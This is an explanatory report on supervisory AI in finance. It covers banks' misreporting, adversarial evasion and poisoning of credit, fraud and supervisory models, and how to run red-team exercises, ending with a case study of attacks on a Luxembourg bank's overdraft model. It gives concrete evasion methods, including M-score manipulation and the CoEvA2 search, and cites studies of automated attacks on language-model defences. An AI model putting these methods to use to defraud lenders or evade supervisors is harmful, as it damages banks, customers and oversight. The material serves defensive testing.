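| Task | Pilot or full deployment | Full deployment |
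|---|---|---|
| Anti-money-laundering supervision | 27% | 10% |
| Supervision and inspection processes | 24% | 5% |
| Automation of regulatory reporting | 22% | 5% |
| Monitoring of systemic risk | 20% | 4% |
| Solvency and liquidity risk of firms | 17% | 6% |
| Stress testing of the financial system | 13% | 4% |

Surveys that count any supervisory technology, including tools without AI, give much higher figures. According to the World Economic Forum (2025), 197 authorities in 140 countries had at least one such tool, up from 54 in 2022. Starling Insights' *Closing the Gap in AI-Powered SupTech* (2026) reports that 85 percent of authorities in advanced economies had one, as did 53 percent in emerging and developing economies. Of the authorities in emerging and developing economies, 30 percent were piloting AI tools or using them in a limited way, compared with 17 percent in 2024.

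An early-warning score estimates the chance that a bank will get into trouble, using ratios such as capital, profit and bad loans. The authority trains it on data from banks that failed and banks that survived. Failure is hard to hide, so the labels are fairly reliable, but the ratios come from returns that the banks file themselves. If several banks hid their bad loans before they failed, the model learns that few reported bad loans are no sign of safety. It then overestimates the risk of honest banks that have few bad loans.

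Other tools look for odd returns by comparing each new figure with the bank's own history and with its peers, and are good at catching typing errors and sudden jumps. But a bank that changes its figures slightly every quarter could stay within the normal range while gradually moving it, like the thief who raised a customer's transfer limit in the earlier example. Some tools look for misreporting more directly. *Artificial Intelligence for Financial Sector Supervision* (Boeddu, Feyen and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 27 authorities in emerging and developing economies, most of them at an early stage with AI. One had a tool that searches a bank's loans for expected losses the bank has not properly recognised.

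Some supervisors use language models to pick out passages in filings and other documents for staff to check. A 2026 report for S&P Global by Fernández, Charnay and colleagues describes a tool at Italy's market regulator that looks for misleading environmental claims in green-bond documents. The tool cut the time per analysis from four hours to ten minutes. But in a 2025 survey of 148 supervisors cited in the report, only 2 percent were making sustained use of generative AI. About two-thirds of the authorities in the Cambridge survey built on models from outside companies. A misleading filing can evade such a model, but it can poison the model only if someone trains the model on filings.

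Fernández and colleagues describe a South Korean platform on which about 130 financial institutions use federated learning to jointly train a model that detects phone scams. This design is more exposed because each institution contributes to the model directly. However, the platform is mainly meant to catch criminals rather than to judge the institutions, so they have less reason to cheat.

### Trading risk at weak banks

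Some of the best evidence of false reporting comes from banks' trading desks, where the truth emerges within days. A bank reports its value-at-risk (VaR), the loss it expects to exceed on only one trading day in 100. Under the rules of the time, its capital requirement for trading was at least three times its ten-day VaR, which banks usually calculated as the one-day VaR times √10. A bank with a true one-day VaR of $70 million needed about $664 million of capital, but reporting $50 million reduced the requirement to about $474 million.

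*The Strategic Under-Reporting of Bank Risk* (Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng, 2017) counts the days on which a bank lost more than its reported VaR, using 497 quarterly observations on 16 large banks in the United States, Canada and Europe from 2002 to 2013. A bank that reports its VaR accurately should have such losses on 1% of trading days, however much risk it takes. That is an average of 0.63 days in a quarter of about 63 trading days. The actual average was 0.54, but it rose from 0.09 before 2007 to 1.52 in 2007–2009.

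The team then compared each bank with itself at other times and allowed for shocks that hit all the banks in the same quarter. When a bank's equity fell by one standard deviation, it had 1.17 more excess losses in the next quarter, over twice the average. The effect was stronger when the whole financial system was under stress. Banks with little equity also reported VaR that responded less to recent market volatility, which suggests that they chose convenient assumptions about volatility.

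A bank hit by the crisis might have lost equity and had a bad risk model at the same time, without intending to mislead. To test this explanation, Begley and colleagues used a threshold in the rules, under which a bank with five or more excess losses in a year faced closer scrutiny and a higher capital multiplier. A bank that had already crossed the threshold had less to lose from further under-reporting, but there is no obvious reason why its model should suddenly have become worse. Banks just above the threshold had almost five times as many excess losses in the next quarter as banks just below it. This makes an innocent explanation much less likely, though it does not prove intent at any particular bank.

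Under-reporting VaR is ordinary misreporting, because the capital rule multiplied the bank's own figure and the authority used no model of its own. It would become poisoning if an authority trained a model on the figures. The weakest banks understated their risk most, so the errors would not cancel out, and the model would underestimate risk at the banks that most needed attention.

### Too many suspicious-activity reports

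Banks can also make data less useful by reporting too much. *A Theory of “Crying Wolf”* (Takáts, 2006) models a bank that is fined for not reporting a transfer that turns out to be money laundering, but not for reporting an innocent one. A share α of transfers are laundering, and the bank sees a signal of whether a transfer is laundering that is right with probability δ.

Suppose 1 percent of transfers are laundering (α) and the signal is right 90 percent of the time for both laundering and innocent transfers (δ). Out of 10,000 transfers, the signal marks 90 of the 100 laundering transfers as suspicious, along with 990 innocent ones. If the bank reports only these, about 8 percent of its reports are correct. If it reports every transfer, only 1 percent are correct, and the authority learns nothing from the reports about where to look.

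The bank reports a transfer that looks innocent when

β₀ × I × F > c,

where β₀ is the chance that such a transfer is laundering after all, I is the chance that investigators discover laundering the bank did not report, F is the fine and c is the cost of filing. In the example β₀ is about 0.11 percent. If filing costs $50 and investigators find one in twenty unreported cases, the bank does best to report every transfer once the fine exceeds roughly $890,000.

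US national totals fit the theory. Fines by FinCEN, the agency that collects the reports, rose from $0.1 million in 2002 to $35 million in 2004. Reports from banks and other deposit-taking institutions grew by about 20,000 a year in 1997–2000 and about 45,000 a year in 2001–2004, but money-laundering prosecutions peaked in 1999 and then declined. The attacks of September 2001 also changed the priorities of banks and investigators, and without data on individual banks, Takáts could not separate the effect of fines from the effects of other changes.

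The banks in Takáts's study were trying to avoid fines, not to mislead anyone, and the study did not examine a machine-learning model. It is therefore evidence of selective reporting, not of a poisoning attack. But a model that treated every report as an example of laundering would learn from mostly wrong labels, and a launderer would benefit from those errors without having caused them.

### Accounts and filings written to pass a model

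A dishonest company can also design its records to get past a particular test. Schreyer, Reimer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Learning of Deepfakes in Accounting*, trained a neural network on a year of one organisation's accounts (307,457 lines) and on a larger synthetic dataset. The network learned what normal entries look like for each kind of business process and could then generate new ones.

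In one example, an invoice for $47,632.45 exceeded a $25,000 approval limit. The attacker evaded this fixed rule by replacing the invoice with five realistic entries, each under the limit, that added up to the same amount. In the other example, a payment of $8,920 stood out because it went to an account the organisation rarely used. The attacker left it in place and added 15 similar payments to make the account look busier. If an auditor's software learns what is normal from the same records it is checking, adding those 15 entries is also a poisoning attack.

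The paper shows how to make such entries but does not measure how many get past an audit. The attacker needs permission to post entries in the live accounting system. The attack targeted auditors' tools rather than a supervisor's model, although an authority that examines companies' ledgers could face it too.

In *Adversarial Machine Learning Attacks on Financial Reporting via Maximum Violated Multi-Objective Attack*, Raff, Benaroch and colleagues (2025) measured the success of their attack against a public formula called the M-score. The formula combines eight ratios from a company's annual accounts, and a score above −1.78 suggests that the company has manipulated its earnings. One ratio, profit not received in cash as a share of total assets, has a weight of 4.679. Adding fictitious profit worth 5 percent of assets therefore raises the score by 0.23, enough to take a company from −2.00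 to −1.77.

The company can hide this by relabelling some of its customers' unpaid bills as another short-term asset. The ratio of unpaid bills to sales, divided by the same ratio a year earlier, has a weight of 0.92 in the score. If that figure starts at 1, relabelling a quarter of the unpaid bills lowers the score by 0.23, back to −2.00, leaving aside any effect on the other ratios.

Raff and colleagues automated the search for such combinations, with advice from two accountants and a lawyer, and made sure that the altered accounts still balanced. In about half of cases, a company could inflate its earnings by 100 to 200 percent while lowering its fraud score by 15 percent. In the other half, it could do only one of the two. The evasion was simulated, and it was an easy case because the score's weights are public.

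A company could also try to evade a model that analyzes text by changing the wording of its reports. If the model estimates the company's performance by counting negative words, the company could describe a bad year in milder language without changing any figures.

### No documented poisoning of an authority's model

None of these studies documents a case in which false regulatory returns corrupted a supervisor's machine-learning model. The closest evidence is that weak banks understate their trading risk, which shows that supervisors receive the kind of false data that could corrupt a model. It is unknown whether such data have changed a trained model's assessment of other banks.

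Few authorities have fully deployed a model that somebody could poison, and an authority might not recognise poisoning if it happened. Supervisors also receive a lot of bad data that nobody falsified. Dohotaru, Prisacaru and colleagues (2025), in *AI for Risk-Based Supervision*, attribute bad data to missing reporting standards, poor communication between business and IT staff, and the continued use of email to collect returns. An authority that found a wrong loss figure in its training data would still have to work out whether the bank intended to deceive it.

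### Counterparties and inspectors

Many of the figures a bank reports also appear in somebody else's records. If one bank reports that it owes another $2 billion and the second reports that it is owed $3 billion, at least one return is wrong. An authority can also check a bank's figures against records from clearing houses, from the custodians that hold the bank's securities, and from a credit register that lists every bank's loans to each company. The 15 invented payments in the accounting example would fail such a check, because the organisation's bank would have no record of them.

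Cross-checks work less well for estimates, because no outsider knows how much the large bank in the hotel example really expects to lose. The authority can compare banks that lend to the same hotel, and question one that calls its loan sound when three others have recorded a loss. This does not work if the hotel borrows from only one bank, or if all the lenders are hiding the same problem.

Inspectors can open the loan files themselves. *The impact of anti-money laundering oversight on banks' suspicious transaction reporting* (Gara, Manaresi and colleagues, 2019) compared Italian banks' reports before and after inspections with those of other banks. Inspections led banks to file more reports, especially when the authority then intervened. The increase was not limited to low-quality reports, so closer oversight need not lead to the flood of useless reports that Takáts described.

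Inspections can also improve a model. If inspectors visit banks at random and find that true losses are 1.2 times the reported ones, the authority can scale up its estimate for all banks. If they visit only the banks they already suspect, a correction based on their findings would be too large.

Inspections work only if the authority wants to find the problem. In *Supranational Rules, National Discretion*, Mosk, Ongena and colleagues studied a 2011 exercise in which the European Banking Authority required banks to raise their capital ratios. They found that banks inflated their reported capital by reducing the deductions that the rules require, without a matching increase in book equity or a reduction in risk. The extent varied widely between countries, which suggests that some national authorities tolerated it.

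### Penalties

A penalty deters false reporting only if it costs the bank more than the lie saves. The penalty in the VaR rules was too small to deter large understatements. Ten or more excess losses in a year raised the capital multiplier from three to four. The bank with a true VaR of $70 million that reported $50 million would then need about $632 million of capital, still less than the $664 million required if it had reported honestly. At the highest multiplier, any understatement of more than 25 percent still saved capital, unless the authority also made the bank correct its figures. The penalty also came late, by which time a weak bank might have recovered and could raise capital more cheaply. Sizova found further evidence of under-reporting in a larger dataset and examined how a regulator could set capital requirements and penalties together so that banks report truthfully.

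Suspicious-activity reports need the opposite correction, because banks already face large fines for reporting too little and none for reporting too much. Takáts proposes lower fines, a fine-free period for banks that report well, and a fee for each report. In the example above, adding a $50 fee to the $50 filing cost would double the fine at which the bank starts to report everything. The authority could return the fees to the banks as a group, so the industry would not pay more overall.

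### Limiting one bank's weight

An authority can also choose an estimate that no single bank can move very far. These are the results for the hotel loans, where the true loss rate is 8 percent:

| Method | Estimated loss rate |
|---|---|
| Total losses divided by total loans | 6.0% |
| No bank counts for more than 20 percent | 7.0% |
| Every bank counts equally | 7.5% |
| Median of the ten banks | 8.0% |

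The median does best here because only one bank lied. But the large bank might really have lost 3 percent, perhaps because it lent only to the best hotels. The true loss rate across all the loans would then be 6 percent, and the median would overstate it. Giving large banks less weight also discards evidence from most of the loans.

Another method is to estimate each bank's loss rate from the other banks' data. The large bank would get a rate of 8 percent whatever it reported, so it would gain nothing from lying about its past losses. If it lied anyway, each honest bank would get a rate of about 5.9 percent, which is too low. Two banks with identical loans could also face different loss rates, which they might challenge as unfair.

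All these methods protect best against one dishonest bank among many honest ones. If six of the ten banks had reported 3 percent, the median would also be 3 percent. Begley and colleagues found that banks under-report most when the whole system is under stress, so many of the returns an authority receives may be wrong at once. Limits on each bank's weight would then give little protection, and the authority would depend on inspections and on records that the banks do not control.

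## How a red-team exercise on a risk model is run

A bank or supervisor can try the attacks described so far on its own model before relying on it. The best-developed procedure to borrow from is the European Central Bank's *TIBER-EU Framework* (2025), which sets out how a financial firm tests itself against people who imitate the hackers most likely to attack it. The framework covers computer systems rather than models, but most of its steps also apply to models. Less guidance exists for AI models specifically. In *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing*, Owotogbe, Nasiri and colleagues (2026) used 74 earlier studies and a survey of 128 practitioners to compile 44 requirements for judging how well an AI system withstands attacks and other changes, but they have not yet tried the requirements in a real audit.

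In the ECB's procedure, a small control team inside the firm runs the test, and the firm's own defenders do not know about it. This table applies the same roles to a risk model:

| Step | Who leads | Resulting document |
|---|---|---|
| Choose the decision at stake | Control team, with the staff who use the model | Scope document |
| Write the threat model | Threat-intelligence provider, with fraud specialists | Threat report |
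| Set rules and legal cover | Control team and lawyers | Contract and risk assessment |
| Grant access | Control team, with the model's owner or vendor | Access log |
| Build and run attacks | Red team, with a domain expert to reject impossible cases | Test plan and attack log |
| Measure and report | Red team, then the defenders | One report from each |
| Repair | Model developers | Repair plan |
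| Retest | Red team | Retest report |
| Decide on use | The committee that approves models | Signed decision, with any conditions |

### The decision and the attacker

The control team first picks a decision to protect, such as approving a $10,000 online loan without a human check. The test then covers the model, the software that prepares its features, the decision threshold and any staff who review cases. Owotogbe and colleagues note that failures can come from interactions between such parts, so a test of the model alone can miss them.

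The team then sets at least one "flag", the ECB's term for the objective the attackers must reach. For a lender, the flag might be to get a loan approved for an applicant whose true risk of default is 25 percent. For a supervisory stress test, it might be to construct a portfolio that lowers a bank's projected loss by $1 billion without making the bank safer.

The scope document should also contain a claim that the test can support or refute. In the scheme used by Owotogbe and colleagues, a claim names the system, the conditions, the acceptable behaviour and the criterion for accepting it. A lender could write, "Version 4 of the model approves fewer than 2 percent of bad applications whose income, loan purpose or amount has been altered by an attacker who sees only the decision." Setting the 2 percent limit before the test keeps the lender from raising it afterwards to fit the results.

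The threat-intelligence provider describes who is likely to attack and how. The ECB requires at least three scenarios, one of which may go beyond known threats. A lender might choose a fraud ring that applies with stolen identities, an employee who changes training labels and, for the speculative scenario, a backdoor in a vendor's model.

### Rules and legal cover

Testers who send a lender false applications without written permission may be committing the offence they are meant to imitate. The contract therefore has to authorise specific acts, list prohibited ones and protect the parties from claims. The ECB's list of prohibited acts includes destroying equipment without authorisation, attacking systems outside the agreed scope, disclosing results and bribing or threatening staff. To simulate the effect of a bribed investigator on a risk model, someone on the control team can change the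 agreed labels in a copy of the data.

The lender should use invented applicants, because a credit check on a real person can appear on that person's credit file. The control team can halt the exercise at any time. It needs a member senior enough to stop a report to the police or the financial-intelligence agency if staff detect a test transfer.

The ECB requires testers to remove their malware and restore the systems after a live test. After a test on a risk model, the test payments and their labels also need to be deleted from the training data and customer histories so that they don't poison the bank's next model.

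### Access in tiers

Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, describe three levels of access for outside testers, which combine access to the model, information about it and time. They wrote for developers of large language models, but a similar scheme suits a risk model:

| Tier | What the testers receive | Attacker it represents |
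|---|---|---|
| Black-box | The application form and the decision | An applicant or a new fraud ring |
| Grey-box | Also the list of features, the score and some similar data | A ring with stolen data or a former employee's help |
| White-box | Also the weights and exact slopes of the model | An insider, or a hacker who has copied the model |
| Outside-the-box | Code, archived training data and internal test results | Someone who can reach the retraining process |

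According to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), the first three tiers are cumulative and the fourth is separate. This matters for poisoning tests because they need the training code and old data but may not need the current weights.

It makes sense to start with the black-box tier. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) calls this the minimum for an informative audit because it shows how the system would behave in practice. But a red team that stops there may miss weaknesses that a more patient attacker would find. The ECB lets the control team give stuck testers a "leg-up", such as access or information that a real attacker could have obtained with more time. For example, a lender might give the testers its feature list after three weeks without a successful attack. The team has to log each leg-up so nobody later mistakes a grey-box success for a black-box one.

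A tester's access depends on how much of the model they hold, not on their job title. In *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026), the typical grey-box investigator is a company that uses another firm's model, and the typical black-box investigator is an outside regulator. A bank that buys a credit model may therefore be unable to run a white-box test unless the purchase contract provides for one. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026) adds that no single party sees everything, since internal teams know the technology best while outsiders often notice behaviour that controlled tests don't produce.

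White-box testers can see a model's internals, which would be valuable to a fraud ring, so Charnock and colleagues suggest temporary accounts that expire automatically, logs of every file opened, and software that lets testers run calculations on the model without copying its weights. Testers also need enough time. The ECB sets aside at least 12 weeks for the attacks themselves, whereas two outside groups had less than a week to evaluate Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025.

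### Testing for evasion

The red team attacks a frozen copy of the model, together with the feature software and the threshold, so no customer is affected. Because the copy doesn't change, anyone can rerun a successful attack later.

The team starts with past loans that ended in default and that the new model correctly rejects. It leaves out bad loans that the model already approves, as Simonetto and colleagues did, because these would count as successes without any attack. The team then limits how much each changeable feature can change and writes down the reason for each limit. Simonetto and colleagues treated 19 features of the Lending Club loans as fixed because the platform controlled them.

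An automatic checker rejects records that break known rules, for example when the instalment does not match the amount and interest rate. The search should follow these rules too, since the *FraudBench* results described earlier show that checking records only at the end can make a model look much safer than it is.

An experienced underwriter then reads the remaining applications and rejects any that could not be real. For example, the rules may not have covered a 23-year-old with 20 years at the same employer. The underwriter should see the altered applications mixed with genuine ones, because someone who knows that every application is altered will probably reject too many.

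Suppose the team makes 400 attempts and the copy approves 90. The checker rejects 24 of the 90 and the underwriter another 18, which leaves 48 successes. The attack success rate is 12 percent, compared with 22.5 percent before the two checks.

The team should repeat the test with different levels of attacker knowledge. Simonetto and colleagues defined ten scenarios, covering five levels of access to the model and its data, each with and without knowledge of the rules that real records obey. On the Lending Club loans, attackers who knew the rules could fool ordinarily trained networks using a surrogate model built from similar data, without the original training set. Surrogate attacks without that knowledge failed completely. A red team that has to guess the rules could therefore pass a model that a fraud ring would beat if a former employee told it the rules.

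For a supervisory model, the testers can act as a bank's trading staff. They receive a realistic balance sheet and a trading budget, and look for the portfolio with the lowest projected loss. The domain expert rejects trades too large for the market, then judges whether the new portfolio is really safer or only has a lower projected loss.

### Testing for poisoning

In a poisoning test, the team replays the model's past retrainings. It rebuilds each version from the data as they stood at the time, first with only the original records and then with injected records added. In a test of accepted frauds, each injected payment must first get past the model in use at that point in the replay. If the model flags the payment, the attacker loses the account, as in the Italian bank experiment.

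The replay can also answer a question which that experiment left open, namely how much of the damage comes from retraining and how much from the false payments in customers' histories. It takes three versions, shown here with illustrative results for 100 test frauds against the targeted customers:

| Replay | Customer histories | Training data | Frauds caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | Original | Original | 90 |
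| History only | With injected payments | Original | 72 |
| Full | With injected payments | With injected payments | 55 |

Here the full attack makes the model miss 35 more frauds than in the clean replay. The false histories account for 18 of these and retraining for the other 17. Delaying the use of new payments in training would therefore prevent only about half of the additional misses.

The team should run the clean replay several times with different random starting weights. In the share-price experiment by Gallagher and colleagues, two clean models differed nearly as much as a clean and a poisoned one. If the clean replays catch between 87 and 92 frauds, a result of 55 is well outside the variation between clean runs. The team also needs a set of trusted test cases that the injected records cannot enter.

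A short replay can miss a slow attack. Zeng and colleagues describe an experiment on artificial data in which serious damage appeared only after the tenth round of poisoning. Many banks may not have kept enough old data to replay that many rounds, and what they kept may already contain undetected fraud.

An authority can run the same kind of test by altering one bank's old returns, re-estimating its own model and comparing the results for all the other banks. In the hotel-loan example, this would have shown that one large bank could move every bank's projected loss rate by 2 percentage points.

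### What to measure

A lender cannot judge how much an attack matters from its success rate alone. The table continues the example of 400 attempts, on the assumption that the attacker is a fraud ring that uses stolen identities and never repays its $10,000 loans.

| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Attack success rate | Successes / attempts | 48 / 400 = 12% |
| Cost per success | (Preparation + cost of all attempts) / successes | ($4,000 + 400 × $50) / 48 = $500 |
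| Expected loss per year | Attempts per year × success rate × loss per success | 1,000 × 12% × $10,000 = $1.2 million |
| Attempts before detection | Average number until staff notice the ring | 25 |
| Harm from the repair | Extra honest applicants refused | 500 of 100,000 |

Cost per success should include whatever the criminal would have to buy, such as identities and forged payslips. Simonetto and colleagues measured computing time instead, which is useful for comparing algorithms but is little help in judging whether a crime would be profitable. This attack clearly would be, since it costs $500 for each $10,000 loan.

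The least certain number in the table is the 1,000 attempts a year, because the lender has to guess it. With 100 attempts the expected loss would be $120,000. The report should show the expected loss for several guesses.

Nobody monitors a frozen copy of the model, so testers have to run a live trial, without telling the fraud staff, to measure how many attempts a fraud ring makes before it is detected. If 12 percent of attempts win a loan and one attempt in 25 leads the staff to the ring, the ring gets an average of three loans before they stop it (25 × 12 percent).

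Suppose a repair cuts the success rate from 12 to 3 percent. At 1,000 attempts a year, it saves $900,000. But the lender also refuses 500 more honest applicants, which costs it $400,000 if each would have brought in $800 of profit. The repair pays for itself only if there are more than about 444 attempts a year. This calculation leaves out the harm to the people refused. Owotogbe and colleagues list fairness and explainability among the properties that repairs can damage, so the lender should check who the 500 are. A demand for payslips, for example, could mainly affect the self-employed.

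### What failed attempts prove

If random attempts succeeded 1 percent of the time, the chance of 300 failures in a row would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5 percent. A team whose 300 random attempts all fail can therefore say with 95 percent confidence that the success rate of such attempts is below about 1 percent. If all n attempts fail, the upper limit at the same confidence is roughly 3 / n.

That may not be low enough. An attacker with a 0.1 percent chance per try who makes 3,000 tries will succeed at least once with a probability of

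1 − 0.999³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 95 percent.

To be 95 percent confident that this attacker had less than a 5 percent chance of any success, the team would have to lower the upper limit on the success rate per attempt to about 0.0017 percent. That would take around 175,000 test attempts without a success, or 58 for each attempt the attacker can make.

A small sample leaves a wide range of possible success rates, even when some attacks succeed. In the live trial by Cartella and colleagues, 6 of 44 altered frauds passed. If the 44 were a random sample, the true rate could be from about 5 to 27 percent. That range includes 7.5 percent, the rate at which a fraud ring breaks even at the illustrative prices used earlier, so the trial could not show whether the attack would make money.

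These figures assume that each attempt has the same chance of success and does not depend on the others, but real attackers learn from earlier attempts. For example, a form might have four fields with ten possible answers each, and the model might approve only one of the 10,000 combinations. There is a 97 percent chance that 300 random attempts would all fail, and the team would then correctly report a random success rate below 1 percent. But if the lender's website shows an estimated interest rate that drops whenever one more field is right, an attacker can solve one field at a time and needs at most 40 attempts.

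Simonetto and colleagues attacked a network that detects traffic from hijacked computers. The network caught 94 percent of the malicious traffic when the attack could call the model 10,000 times, but only 1 percent when it could make 40,000 calls. A second network caught 95 percent at both limits, and the extra calls also made little difference in tests on Lending Club loans. If an attack rarely succeeds, a red team therefore can't tell from that result alone whether the model would withstand an attack with more calls.

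Attackers can also study the defence. *The Attacker Moves Second* re-examined 12 defences for language models, most of which had attack success rates near zero in their original evaluations. Attacks designed for each defence succeeded more than 90 percent of the time against most of them.

For a simple model, the team can calculate the most that an attacker could lower the estimated risk, however much the attacker learns. In the logistic regression used earlier, suppose the lender's checks prevent anyone from overstating income by more than $20,000 or hiding more than 0.1 of card utilisation, and that no other feature can change. The log-odds can then fall by at most 0.6 + 0.3 = 0.9, so an applicant whose true features give a risk above about 21 percent cannot get under the 10 percent limit. Similar proofs exist for neural networks, but they can take a lot of computation. In either case,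 the guarantee fails if the attacker finds a way around the checks.

### Report, repair and retest

Under the ECB's timetable, the red team submits its report within four weeks of the last attack. The defenders then write their own report, matching what they noticed to what the attackers did, and the two groups review the attacks together within ten weeks of the last one. For a risk model, the red team's report should list both failed and successful attacks, with the tier of access and the leg-ups used in each. Few people should have a copy, because the report could help someone defraud the lender. The ECB requires a code name for the tested firm.

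For each weakness, the repair plan lists the cause, the proposed change, the person responsible and a completion date. It also states the risk of leaving the weakness unrepaired, in case the best repair would turn away too many honest customers.

The retest has to include new attacks on the repaired model. One credit network that Simonetto and colleagues protected with adversarial training refused 52 percent of bad loans under a single gradient attack, but only 15 percent under their full combination of attacks. A lender that retested with the gradient attack alone would have thought the repair had largely worked. The team should also measure accuracy on honest customers again, since the repair may have changed it.

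The exercise ends with a decision on whether the lender should launch the model. The approving committee compares the results with the claim in the scope document and can accept the model, reject it or accept it with conditions. If the 12 percent success rate had fallen only to 3 percent, the model would still have missed the 2 percent criterion. The committee might then have allowed it for loans up to $2,000 and sent larger ones to an underwriter. The ECB's exercise has no pass or fail because its purpose is to help the firm learn.

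The model's approval should name the exact version tested. Owotogbe and colleagues warn that test evidence can go out of date when the data, the model or its use changes. The ECB treats one exercise every three years as normal, but a bank that retrains monthly will use 36 versions in that time. The bank could rerun the stored attacks automatically after each retraining and bring back the red team when it adds a feature, changes supplier or notices a new kind of fraud.

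### Validation, penetration tests and stress tests

A red-team exercise does not replace the other tests that banks already run.

| Test | Main question | Source of the trouble | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Validation | Is the model sound and accurate? | Modelling errors and ordinary change | Lies that nobody yet had a reason to tell |
| Penetration test | Can an intruder break into this system? | A hacker | A false statement on an ordinary form |
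| Stress test | How much would the bank lose in a severe recession? | The economy | A portfolio chosen to suit the test's formula |
| Red-team exercise | Can someone obtain a wrong answer, and at what cost? | An opponent who reacts to the model | Ordinary errors and attacks the team did not think of |

A penetration test usually checks a single system for technical flaws. The ECB points out that such a test does not cover a full attack on a firm's people, processes and technology together. Suppose a penetration tester finds that a stolen password opens the database of fraud labels. That finding doesn't show what an intruder could do to the model, but a red team can test this by changing 20 labels in a copy of the database, retraining the model on it and counting the extra frauds that get through.

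A stress test simulates different economic conditions but assumes that nobody is trying to mislead the test. A red-team exercise can also target the supervisory models used in stress tests. An audit is broader than any of these tests because the auditor judges whether the evidence as a whole supports the bank's claim about its model.

### AI agents as testers

As of 2026, AI agents can do much of the search for attacks. Dheekonda, Pearce and Landers (2026), in *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era*, describe an agent built by their company, Dreadnode. A tester states a goal in ordinary language, and the agent selects from more than 45 attacks, runs them and writes up the results. It can test ordinary classifiers as well as language models. The company says this reduces weeks of work to hours. However, its case study tested a language model, so the results do not show how well the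 agent would do against a credit model.

Agents can also invent attacks. In *Claudini* (2026), agents read the code and results of 33 known methods for attacking language models, wrote new versions, tested them within a fixed computing budget and revised them using the results. Against one model, their best method succeeded 80 percent of the time, compared with 48 percent for the best existing one. Most of the progress came from recombining and tuning known methods, and agents that started without those methods did much worse. A bank using such an agent should therefore supply it with attacks designed for tabular financial data. *Claudini* argues that any test of a defence should include at least this kind of automated search.

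Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues (2025) found in *AutoAdvExBench* that a combination of agents broke 87 percent of image-classifier defences designed as practice exercises, but only 37 percent of those from real research. Newer agents would probably do better. The task suits agents because a program can check at once whether an attack has worked, as the earlier version of *AutoAdvExBench* (2025) explains.

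Automation also makes it easier to keep attacking after the first attempts fail. *Risk-Adjusted Harm Scoring for Automated Red Teaming for LLMs in Financial Services* (2026) found that language models that withstood early rounds of attack often failed in later ones. Other agents look for software flaws, as a penetration tester would. *Red-Teaming the Agentic Red-Team* (2026) examined 12 popular open-source agents of this kind, all designed to work without human help. A bank could use one kind of agent to look for a way into its training database and another to work out which records to change.

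An AI agent used as a tester needs the same written limits as a human tester, and technical barriers to enforce them. It is safest to run the agent in a closed system that holds the frozen copy of the risk model and has no connection to live accounts.

The domain expert's work is harder to automate. An agent rewarded for every approval may exploit gaps in the checker and produce thousands of applications that no real person could submit. At two minutes each, an underwriter would need about 167 hours to read 5,000 of them. Instead, the underwriter can read a random sample of 200, and the team can use the share they reject as unrealistic to correct the agent's success rate. The team can then turn the reasons for rejection into new rules for the checker and run the agent again.

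## What red-team exercises find and what they miss

Very few published exercises have attacked a model that a financial firm was using. The most detailed took place at BGL BNP Paribas, a bank in Luxembourg. Ghamizi, Cordy and colleagues worked with the bank's data-science team and knew of no earlier study that had attacked an industrial system in finance (*Search-Based Adversarial Testing and Improvement of Constrained Credit Scoring Systems*, 2020).

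### The overdraft model at a Luxembourg bank

When a payment would take a customer's account below zero, the bank's model approves the overdraft or recommends refusing it. Approved payments go through automatically. An employee reviews the rest and can overrule the model. The system had processed more than 400,000 requests in 30 months.

The model is a random forest of 500 trees that uses 46 features, including the payment amount and the customer's balance. Without an attacker, it had an AUC of 0.88 and an accuracy of 80 percent on 125,000 requests held out from training.

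The team assumed that an attacker could alter 16 of the 46 features to obtain an overdraft that the bank should refuse. The payment still had to exceed the balance, and the team counted only overdrafts of more than 1,000 currency units as worth stealing. Linked features also had to agree. The bank kept its real rules for linked features secret, but the paper gives a similar one, in which a customer's debt ratio must equal monthly repayments divided by monthly income.

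The team began with three existing attacks. One works directly on decision trees, and the other two (PGD and CW2) need a neural network as a surrogate.

| Attack | Changed the model's answer | Changed the answer and obeyed the rules |
|---|---|---|
| Tree attack | 74.9% | 0% |
| PGD on a surrogate | 17.3% | 0% |
| CW2 on a surrogate | 80.0% | 0% |

A red team that stopped here could have reported a success rate of 80 percent or zero, depending on whether it checked the rules, and either figure would have misled the bank.

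The team then wrote a genetic algorithm, CoEvA2, that looks for valid records from the start. It gives each candidate record a score, and lower is better:

score = 2 × P + d + 100 × (1 / amount) + 1,000 × v

P is the model's estimated probability that the request belongs in the "reject" class, d is the distance from the original request, and v measures how badly the record breaks the rules. The amount is rescaled. Each search starts with 40 random variants of one rejected request. It then keeps the better half, combines and alters them, and repeats these steps 10,000 times.

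The researchers ran the search on 4,000 requests that the model had correctly rejected. For 17.2 percent of the requests, it found a record that obeyed the rules and that the model approved. For 8.45 percent of the requests, the overdraft was also above 1,000. When the researchers removed d from the score, none of the results obeyed the rules. When they removed the overdraft amount instead, the search found a valid record for every request and the model approved 18.8 percent, but none for more than 1,000.

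Ghamizi and colleagues also report more than 13,000 valid attacks, but these came from only about 340 requests. Each search ended with a population of 40, so most of the 13,000 must be variations on the same 340 attacks.

A customer could hardly have run this search. It scores up to 400,000 candidates for each request and needs the model's probability for each one, but a customer learns only whether the payment went through. The team suggest that 200 rounds might be enough for a well-chosen request, but that still means scoring 8,000 candidates. The result is more relevant to attacks by an insider or someone with a copy of the model.

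### The repair and its cost

To repair the model, the team added 4,000 of the successful attacks to the training data with the correct label, "reject", and retrained the model. They then ran CoEvA2 on 4,000 other requests, and it failed every time. By the 3 / n rule given earlier, the success rate of this attack is now probably below 0.075 percent, provided the attacker searches no longer than the team did.

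The computing requirements were modest. A run on 4,000 requests took about 24 days on six processor cores, or nine minutes per request, and the repair and retest needed one run each. The paper does not report how accurate the retrained model was on ordinary requests, which matters more than the computing time because the model may have stopped the attack partly by refusing more honest customers.

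The team avoided some of this risk by running the two models side by side. The bank treats a payment as a suspected attack if the original model approves it and the repaired one rejects it, and otherwise follows the original. The drawback is the time staff spend checking these suspected attacks. If the original model approved 10,000 overdrafts a month and the repaired one rejected 2 percent of them, staff would have 200 more cases to check, or about 33 hours of work at ten minutes each.

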